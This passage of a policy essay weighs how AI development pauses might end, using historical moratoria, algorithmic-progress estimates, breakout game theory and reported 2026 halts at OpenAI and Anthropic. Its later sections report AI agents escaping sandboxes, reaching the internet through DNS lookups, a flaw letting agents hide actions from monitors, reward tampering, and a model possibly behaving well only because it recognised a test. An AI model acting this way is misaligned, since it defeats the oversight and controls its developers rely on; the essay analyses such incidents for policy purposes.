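Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that tests would restart that autumn. The decision became public on 31 August, and the first test took place the next day. The JFK Library counts 31 Soviet tests over the next three months, while Russian records published in the 1990s list 59 by the end of the year. The largest bomb, tested on 30 October, had a yield of 58 megatons according to the JFK Library and about 50 according to most later estimates. Even the lower figure is more than 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima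 bomb.

The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not return to atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, after President Kennedy had tried and failed to get an agreement, so the Soviet Union had almost eight months of atmospheric testing to itself. When a halt has no inspections, one side can secretly prepare to break it while the other still complies.

The surge in testing after the moratorium may have cancelled out its effect. The three countries carried out 246 tests between September 1961 and the end of 1962. The table estimates how many tests the moratorium prevented, using two assumptions about how many the countries would have carried out without it.

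| Assumed normal pace | Tests avoided in the 34-month halt | Extra tests in the next 16 months | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 a year, as in 1957 | 156 | 173 | 17 more tests |
| 116 a year, as in 1958 | 329 | 91 | 238 fewer tests |

The 1958 figure is probably too high, since all three countries hurried to finish tests before the halt. If the 1957 figure is used instead, the moratorium of nearly three years had not reduced the total number of tests by the end of 1962. It still delayed radioactive fallout and gave diplomats time to negotiate, but they had no treaty when it ended.

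#### The treaty of 1963

Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public fear of the renewed tests with finally forcing serious negotiations. On 5 August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but France did not. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that diplomats had spent years trying to ban all tests. They avoided the dispute over inspection by leaving underground tests legal, and the three countries went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

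Barnett goes straight from the 1958 moratorium to the 1963 treaty, as if the treaty had made the earlier halt permanent. He leaves out the moratorium's collapse and the almost two years of testing before the treaty. He also describes the moratorium as a halt to above-ground tests, although it covered underground tests too. The treaty was a new and narrower agreement, much closer to the American offer of 1960, and the moratorium's failure created part of the pressure for it.

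This makes the case better evidence that a pause can have an uncontrolled end than that temporary bans become permanent. Of the five cases, it also most resembles a possible AI pause between the United States and China, because two rivals distrusted each other, inspection was difficult, and a third country kept working.

### What separated the five cases

The table puts the cases side by side. It counts the recombinant DNA halt only until Asilomar, although some experiments had to wait longer.

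| Moratorium | Original term | Condition for lifting | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | Better understanding of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists, then NIH | Work restarted in steps after seven months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | None | A new government policy | US health officials | Lifted after 38 months, with new restrictions in 2025 |
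| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | A safety review | Government and parliament | Became a phase-out, completed in 2023 |
| Commercial whaling, agreed 1982 | None, with a review by 1990 | Stock assessment, and later an inspection scheme | Three-quarters of voting members | Still in force in 2026 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, then two more months, then none | None in force, though the aim was a treaty | Each government for itself | Collapsed after 34 months |

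The stated conditions for ending these moratoria are a poor guide to what happened. The whaling ban stayed after scientists produced a safe method, while the biologists restarted with many of their questions unanswered. The default when nobody agrees seems to matter more. The whaling ban continued unless the commission acted, whereas each nuclear power remained free to test if they did nothing. A few officials could end the virus funding pause by publishing a document.

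The decision-makers' interests also mattered. Biologists wanted to return to their experiments, and NIH exists to fund research. By 2011 many German voters wanted to end nuclear power whatever the safety review found, and many members of the whaling commission likewise wanted to end whaling. An AI pause would be easier to lift if AI companies had a large say, but they would have an incentive to accept weak safety measures.

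These five cases don't give a reliable probability that an AI pause would end in any particular way. Even if they were a random sample of past moratoria, one collapse in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72% (95% confidence interval). But Barnett chose four of them to illustrate an argument, and the fifth is famous because it has lasted so long. Small halts like the one in Cambridge are easy to forget, so a list of well-known cases probably makes moratoria look more dramatic than they usually are.

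The commercial stakes were also lower than they are in AI. There was hardly any genetic engineering industry in 1974, and whaling was in decline by 1982. German utilities lost a lot of money, but no foreign competitor could gain a decisive advantage over Germany from its exit from nuclear power. The nuclear powers did fear falling behind, and their test moratorium was the one that collapsed.

Finally, most of these technologies changed slowly while the work was on hold. A whaling ship was no more powerful after five years in port. Bomb designers could keep working on paper between 1958 and 1961, but they needed tests to find out whether their designs worked. AI algorithms, however, could keep improving during a pause on large training runs. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months. If AI algorithms kept improving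 at that rate during a halt as long as the nuclear one, developers could get about 14 times as much out of the same chips by the end.

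## Measurements of how far AI could jump when a pause ends

An overhang builds up during a pause on large training runs because other AI work continues. Companies can keep buying better chips to run their existing models for customers. Researchers can keep testing new training methods in small experiments, clean up old data, and use existing models to generate more.

Training datasets have grown about 2.5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Including better algorithms, effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year. If a two-year pause stopped only large training runs and everything else continued at the same rate, the effective compute available would be about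 a hundred times greater when the pause ended than when it began.

Without a pause, developers would have had the same hundredfold increase, spread over several generations of models. An overhang therefore cancels some of the delay the pause was meant to achieve and concentrates the progress in one step, but it doesn't make dangerous AI arrive earlier than it would have without a pause.

Governments could limit the supply of chips, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Algorithms are much harder to control, so the size of the jump when a pause ends depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve.

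### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. If a third of last year's computing power is enough, algorithms have improved threefold.

The halving time of about eight months that Carlsmith cites comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of text it trains on. They treated each year's better methods as equivalent to enlarging the model and the dataset by fixed percentages, and chose the percentages that best fitted the data. The data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). By this estimate, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, with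 a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times.

This estimate covers only pretraining and stops before the recent "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses newer data and combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

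To separate algorithms from computing power, Ho and colleagues assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computing power used to train it, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta. Models in one family share the same training recipe, so differences between them show what extra computing power achieves by itself. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

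The range around that figure runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 models alone would give about fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 models about twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that favours an international halt, has published an even higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several levels of test performance, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computing power than any before them. The median line gives 16-fold progress a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

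These figures measure *catch-up* progress, or how quickly a capability becomes cheaper after someone first reaches it. Latecomers can train on text written by a stronger model (distillation), and they know the goal is achievable. Progress at the frontier could be much slower because there is no stronger model to learn from.

A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that its estimates for different levels of performance ranged from almost no progress to more than 19,000-fold a year. He suspected that two inefficient models had distorted the results. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. The critic accepted that his explanation was wrong but still expected the method to overestimate progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests. The two made similar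 forecasts for the following year, roughly 13-fold and 20-fold, and the author gave an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho works, reviews the evidence and offers a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Some other recent estimates are lower. In 2025 Amodei guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives 3.2-fold, based on the falling price of running freely available models after allowing for cheaper hardware. This measures the cost of using AI, and training may have improved faster.

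### The size of the jump

The table shows how much effective compute would grow during a pause from better algorithms alone, if they kept improving at the old rate.

| Yearly improvement | After six months | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 9 times | 243 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 36 times | 7,776 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

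The five-year figures greatly exaggerate the change in what AI could do. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability, so a 7,776-fold increase adds only about five times as much as a sixfold one. They estimate that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed the same. At that rate, capability would jump by 0.15 units at the end of a six-month pause, 0.6 at the end of a two-year pause, and 1.5 at the end of a five-year pause. By comparison, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units.

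The estimates of the yearly rate also differ less on this scale. Over five years, the Llama 2 estimate implies a thousandfold increase in effective compute and a capability jump of 1.3 units, while the Llama 3.1 estimate implies a three-millionfold increase and a jump of 2.0 units. A low k makes the increase in effective compute larger partly because it means extra computing power is less useful.

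The same figures can be used to estimate how much of the delay would remain after the jump. Leading models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, so a two-year pause would hold back about 1.1 units of progress. If developers immediately regained 0.6 units, the pause would still have delayed AI by about 11 months. The estimate for algorithms alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the jump could cancel between 18% and 91% of the delay. If chips also kept accumulating during the pause, the jump could cancel nearly all of the delay.

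A jump of 1.5 units would still be dangerous. The new system would be much further ahead of its predecessor than GPT-5 was of GPT-4, and engineers would have to make it safe with no intermediate models to learn from.

### How soon an outsider could catch up

A paused leader also has to worry about developers who never stopped. If an outsider has a share *s* of the leader's computing power, and algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the outsider reaches the frozen frontier after

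t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

years. The last column of the table shows how many chips would be enough after three years if the original model took 100,000.

| Yearly improvement | With 10% of the leader's computing power | With 1% | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3,700 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 460 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 24 |
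| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | Less than one |

The top row is close to the rate Carlsmith used when he judged that controls on computing power could hold for a few years but perhaps not for decades. At sixfold progress, a three-year pause would hold only if inspectors could find every cluster of about 460 chips or more. At MIRI's rates, even a pause of a few years would be too long unless governments also restricted research.

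Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI draws that conclusion in *The Closing Window*. (He is not Matthew Barnett, who warned that a pause might never end.) He cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such limits might be feasible because few people can advance the frontier, and a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed for a secret project. The limits would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

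The bottom right entry in the table is impossible, since nobody can train a model that once took 100,000 chips on a fraction of one chip. Progress may be sixtyfold during a year or two of rapid copying, but it can't continue at that rate for long.

### Why a pause would slow the build-up

The calculations so far assume that algorithms would improve as fast during a pause as before it. Each result is therefore an upper limit for the rate of improvement it uses, and the real figures could be much lower because research on algorithms depends on computing power and staff.

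Developers can't always tell from a small experiment whether an idea will work in a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A ban on large training runs would leave researchers unsure which ideas were worth keeping.

Some innovations also save more computing power as models grow. In an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design in a very small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If that trend held up to the size of recent large runs, the saving would exceed 20,000-fold, mostly from two changes in method. Some gains that past estimates attributed to new ideas may therefore have come from using old ideas at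 a larger scale, and those gains would stop during a pause.

This evidence is weak because it extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. It also suggests that if chips kept accumulating during the pause, an innovation that works best in large models would show its full value only in the first large run afterward, and nobody could have tested that beforehand.

Two studies of released models also suggest that the jump at the frontier would be modest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to computing power, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5. Over the same period, the computing power needed to reach more modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. The leader might gain little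 from a pause while outsiders caught up quickly, which would make the pause harder to maintain but the jump at its end smaller.

The other study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), uses about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best scores achievable on six tests with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits these limits to older models and checks them against later ones. The limits held on four of the tests, with an error below 2%, but later models kept exceeding them in mathematics. A pause on pretraining might therefore do little to hold back AI's mathematical ability.

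It is also unclear whether algorithmic research could keep up its pace with a fixed supply of computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI could keep speeding up its own development without more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, so progress would slow if the supply of chips and staff stopped growing. They stress that the data are poor and that the 9% figure has been rising.

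Outsiders would slow down too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that gets about 80% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. Distillation has the same limit, because it can help an outsider match the best existing model but not surpass it.

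A pause that covers research would reduce the jump further. If it slowed algorithmic progress to a third of its previous speed, the two-year figure would fall from 36 times to 3.3 times, and the five-year figure from 7,776 times to about 20 times.

Even the highest figures in the tables could prove too low. Carlsmith warns that AI systems could speed up the research, and a pause on training would not prevent the use of existing models for this. Epoch AI's post gives roughly a 15% chance that fully automated AI research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year. Better data may also matter more than new algorithms, and researchers can prepare it without large training runs. In the year before the post, models improved considerably even though training compute hardly grew.

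### Whether the jump is a reason to avoid long pauses

Opponents of a long pause argue that the jump grows with every year of waiting. The usual reply is that governments could limit the size of the first training runs after the pause and raise the limit gradually. This would work only if the pause ended by agreement, since a country that had broken the pause would be unlikely to respect the limit.

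Matthew Barnett worries that governments would fear the jump too much to end a pause. Each postponement would make the jump larger, giving them more reason to postpone again.

Whether this loop takes hold depends on how fast safety research proceeds. Suppose the extra danger from a sudden restart is proportional both to the size of the jump in capability and to the risk that safety research has not yet removed, and that algorithmic progress adds the same amount to the jump each year. If research halves the remaining risk every year, the extra danger peaks about 17 months into the pause and then falls. If the risk halves only once a decade, the extra danger keeps growing for more than 14 years, and at each review during that time the government would have a stronger reason to extend the pause.

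The proportional rule is only a guess, but it suggests that Barnett's loop is a serious problem mainly when safety research is slow, which is also when advocates want the longest pauses. A 14-year halt would give outsiders plenty of time to catch up, so the loop would probably end in a breakdown.

A falling ceiling on training compute, like the one Yudkowsky proposed, could stop the jump from growing, but it would have to fall quickly. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, a ceiling that allowed no increase in capability would have to fall from that level to about 3 × 10²⁴ after two years and 10²² after five. Governments that kept lowering the ceiling would face a smaller jump when the pause ended, but they would have to police more and more developers.

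### Why the first to resume gains most

When a pause breaks down, every participant has stored-up progress, but the first to resume can use it before the others restart. The Soviet Union gained almost eight months of atmospheric nuclear testing to itself this way when it resumed in 1961.

In Gan's model, a follower that secretly resumes development catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted, because computing power keeps accumulating. He assumes that it doubles every six months. A follower that resumes on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of compliance it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months even if it resumed on the first day.

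Gan scores each outcome for a country: 3.2 if it resumes AI development alone, 2.5 if both sides keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other side advances. Each country therefore does best by breaking the agreement unnoticed and worst by keeping to it after the other has stopped.

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. At the start, a 32% chance of discovering a secret restart in time is enough, because a country that gets caught ends up in a race. As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance, so inspections cost more. After 18.9 months, the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. The agreement could last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it would never begin if they cost twice as much.

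These dates are illustrations. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and the result depends heavily on how dangerous he assumes resuming would be. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause and 20% if one breaks out. If the second figure were above 34%, keeping the pause would be better than breaking it under his formula. In Carlsmith's example, rushing ahead alone carries a 50% risk, so neither country would want to go first. Leaders who believed the risk was only 20% might resume anyway.

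Whoever resumes first can still lose the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks a three-year pause on the first day and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, after 39.6 months. An early restart helps the follower only if it can exploit its temporary lead, for example through a military or cyber advantage.

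According to Carlsmith, secret research creates the same pressure. If countries can't check whether their rivals are improving algorithms, each may continue its own work even while its large clusters are idle. This secret work limits how long the pause can last, and countries that expect it to end may defect early or never sign.

In Gan's model, most of the benefit of a pause comes in its early years. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A joint pause of one year, with safety research continuing, reduces it to 27%. Two years reduce it to 7%, three to 2.3% and four to 1.5%. An agreement that lasted only 18.9 months would therefore achieve most of the reduction. But these figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI can prevent a catastrophe in the other. If the other country's programme runs to completion on its own, the risk after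 a two-year pause is still 79%.

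## What the AI companies' pauses of 2026 showed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their own AI development, and most of those pauses have ended. Nobody has tried a joint pause like the one in Gan's model.

Most of the halts concerned *reinforcement learning* (RL), a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. The model does each task in an *environment*, a simulated workplace with its own tools and grader. It is supposed to stay inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer system, but training for reward may lead it to cheat the grader or break out.

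### OpenAI stops twice

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In response, OpenAI switched off its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Engineers soon restored the ability to run code in a more limited form, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

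OpenAI also stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

By then OpenAI was also worried about its next flagship model, Astra. Early evidence suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, an ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as "Critical". On 7 August the company paused some of the work on Astra and told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

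OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while staff set stricter standards for the safety and security of its training environment. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The company released Astra on 3 September. The release didn't depend on the largest run, which was for future versions of the model.

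The new standards included a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every step and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If an alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the run.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If all the company's work needed monitoring, it would get about 17% less done with the same chips, and after 12 weeks it would have lost as much work as in a two-week shutdown. The real loss is smaller because much of the work is exempt. Still, conditions for restarting, such as monitoring, could slow a company more than the halt itself.

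#### Eleven days in September

In September, less than a month after OpenAI restarted the big run, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It reached an outside chatbot through the lookups that turn website names into addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

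News of the pause came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was investigating other agents, which had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The company set no end date. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, it said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses in future.

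During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also barred internet access during frontier training (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*). OpenAI announced this on 23 October, three weeks after the restart.

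The September escape casts doubt on the decision to end the August halt. OpenAI had already begun to introduce network controls meant to stop one compromised system from opening a route to the internet, but a configuration error let a model through. Another August safeguard seems to have worked, because OpenAI says its monitoring caught the escape.

Nobody outside OpenAI confirmed that it was ready to restart training. On 22 October Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after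 security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). In November it introduced Control Room, a system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. The Insider reports that each task has its own identifier and that any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. Such a system would make it easier to pause one part of the research while the rest continues.

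### Anthropic repairs its training

Anthropic's first halt of the year came before any public incident. By the spring, its staff were creating RL environments faster than reviewers could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. In April the company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

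At about the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, because an outside tester had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic stopped all outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It restarted the outside tests under new rules that require testers to use sealed sandboxes, tell the model exactly what is off limits and watch each test as it happens.

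Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built software to detect and block escape attempts. Most RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still awaiting human review and others a better version of the software. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes this pause as apparently smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause.

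The public learned about this halt late. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company had probably paused the risky environments by then. The statement could still be accurate, since most training continued, but it gave outsiders a poor idea of what was happening.

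### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, used to require a pause in training if its models' abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic rolled back this requirement in February 2026. Under the new version, according to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped to make its systems safe, less careful rivals could carry on.

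RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping for good, because someone else would build it instead.

However, the same numbers can justify a short pause. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise be sure to finish first, and a pause would raise its own chance of success from 80% to 85%. The pause would be worthwhile if it gave rivals less than a 20% chance of overtaking. A company with a long lead could easily meet this condition, but one only weeks ahead might not.

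The weakness of the new policy is that the lead condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Amodei himself says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's remaining promise is to stop if it ever concludes that nobody can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would notice in time. Anthropic's record supports this doubt. After investigating the summer's incidents, the company admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

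Even so, Anthropic carried out its April freeze, summer halts and November delay after dropping the pledge, so the written commitment was clearly not necessary for short halts. The company has not faced a long halt with no repair in sight, which would be a much harder test.

### A delay with no incident behind it

Anthropic says no security incident led it to postpone pretraining in November. Amodei said the company would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also postponed full internal use of one frontier model (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*). It paused the general release of new frontier models as well (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to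 improve safety*).

Dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company has also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes them harder to steal. In a small example of an overhang, smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time, though Amodei says not all of it.

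Six weeks is a large part of a few months' lead. It is also slightly longer than the month that Kokotajlo's audience expected a leading company to give up after automating its research.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone else replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be a serious scandal, and that an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic now has independent evaluators inside the company who could help settle such questions, but thezvi complains that the AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

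Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a listed company can announce a short delay without an immediate financial penalty. Investors could react very differently to a year-long delay during which competitors released better models.

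### Why the halts ended so quickly

The table compares the main halts. The companies themselves decided when each condition had been met.

| Halt | Length announced in advance | Condition for restarting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL on models for release, summer | None | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest RL run, summer | None | New safety and security standards | Restarted on 28 August |
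| OpenAI, most capable models, September | None | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
| Anthropic, changes to RL environments, April | Not stated | Repair and fresh approval of faulty environments | About a month |
| Anthropic, outside hacking tests, summer | None | New rules for testers | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, higher-risk RL, summer | None | Detection software or manual review | Several weeks, with some environments still on hold on 31 August |
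| Anthropic, pretraining, November | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Due to end in January |

No halt that began without an end date is known to have become a long one. The companies mostly had a list of repairs, and engineers could check whether a sandbox leaked or a grader was open to cheating. The companies could also restart one workload at a time, as NIH did with genetic engineering in the 1970s. They never asked for proof that an AI system was safe. Barnett fears that a pause will continue by default because nobody can provide such proof.

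OpenAI's September condition was vaguer, since confidence in safeguards can mean almost anything. Its pause was still the shortest of those with a known length. OpenAI judged its own readiness and wanted to resume work, so the vague condition did little to delay it. A vague condition judged by a divided international body could instead prolong a pause, as happened with whaling.

We can therefore learn little from these cases about the danger that a government ban would become permanent. They are better evidence of the opposite danger, that a developer will resume too early. The companies may also have made other halts that they never disclosed, including any that went badly.

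### How much danger the halts removed

No one has measured how much the halts lowered the risk of catastrophe, though the companies did test for particular kinds of bad behaviour. To find out whether faulty environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree (Anthropic).

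This is good evidence that repairing environments can prevent some dangerous behaviour. It is less clear how much this would help in ordinary training, because the experiment concentrated on environments already known to be faulty.

OpenAI's evidence is harder to interpret. The company gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby that they weren't supposed to attack. OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra was a new model with many changes to its training, some of which began long before the pause, so the test can't isolate the effect of the extra weeks. Astra may also have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

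In the earlier example of a 20% risk that halves with every year of safety work, 11 days of work would lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points, and six weeks by 1.5. If the risk takes ten years to halve, six weeks would lower it by less than 0.2 points. Even these figures assume that the whole industry stops, whereas in 2026 each company's rivals kept working. Anthropic continued to release new models during the autumn, and by mid-November OpenAI had been training on its best models again for about six weeks.

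Faster progress can also make up for a short delay. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace lasted for a year and the company lost six weeks completely, it would still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks as in 92 weeks at the old rate.

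## Proposals for lifting a pause in stages

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to end their halts. A pause that binds rival companies or countries needs a condition for ending it that all of them accept, and a judge they all trust to decide when that condition is met. Several groups have drafted proposals for such a pause, but most give far more detail about stopping AI development than about restarting it.

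### What has to be true, and who decides

Under the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, governments would lift a prohibition on developing superintelligence only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met. Its signatories also interpret it differently. One wrote in Asia Times that it was a call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

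Governments could use a survey to test for scientific consensus. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people would turn out extremely badly. The prohibition could end once fewer than, for example, 5% gave that answer. But governments would first have to agree on who counts as a scientist, and many AI researchers work for companies that would want to resume development.

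Public support is easier to poll, but the existing poll measured only support for waiting. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This doesn't show how many people would want to go ahead once scientists agreed. The poll also covered only people in the United States.

The campaign group PauseAI gives two standards for ending a pause. Its page *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes a pause of "indeterminate length" that lasts until there is "a broad consensus that we know how to develop frontier AIs safely", but later says that development should resume once "provably safe AI" becomes possible. The second standard is much higher. Experts could agree on the basis of strong but incomplete evidence, whereas a proof needs an exact definition of safe behaviour,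 and perhaps nobody can write one for a system that acts freely in the world.

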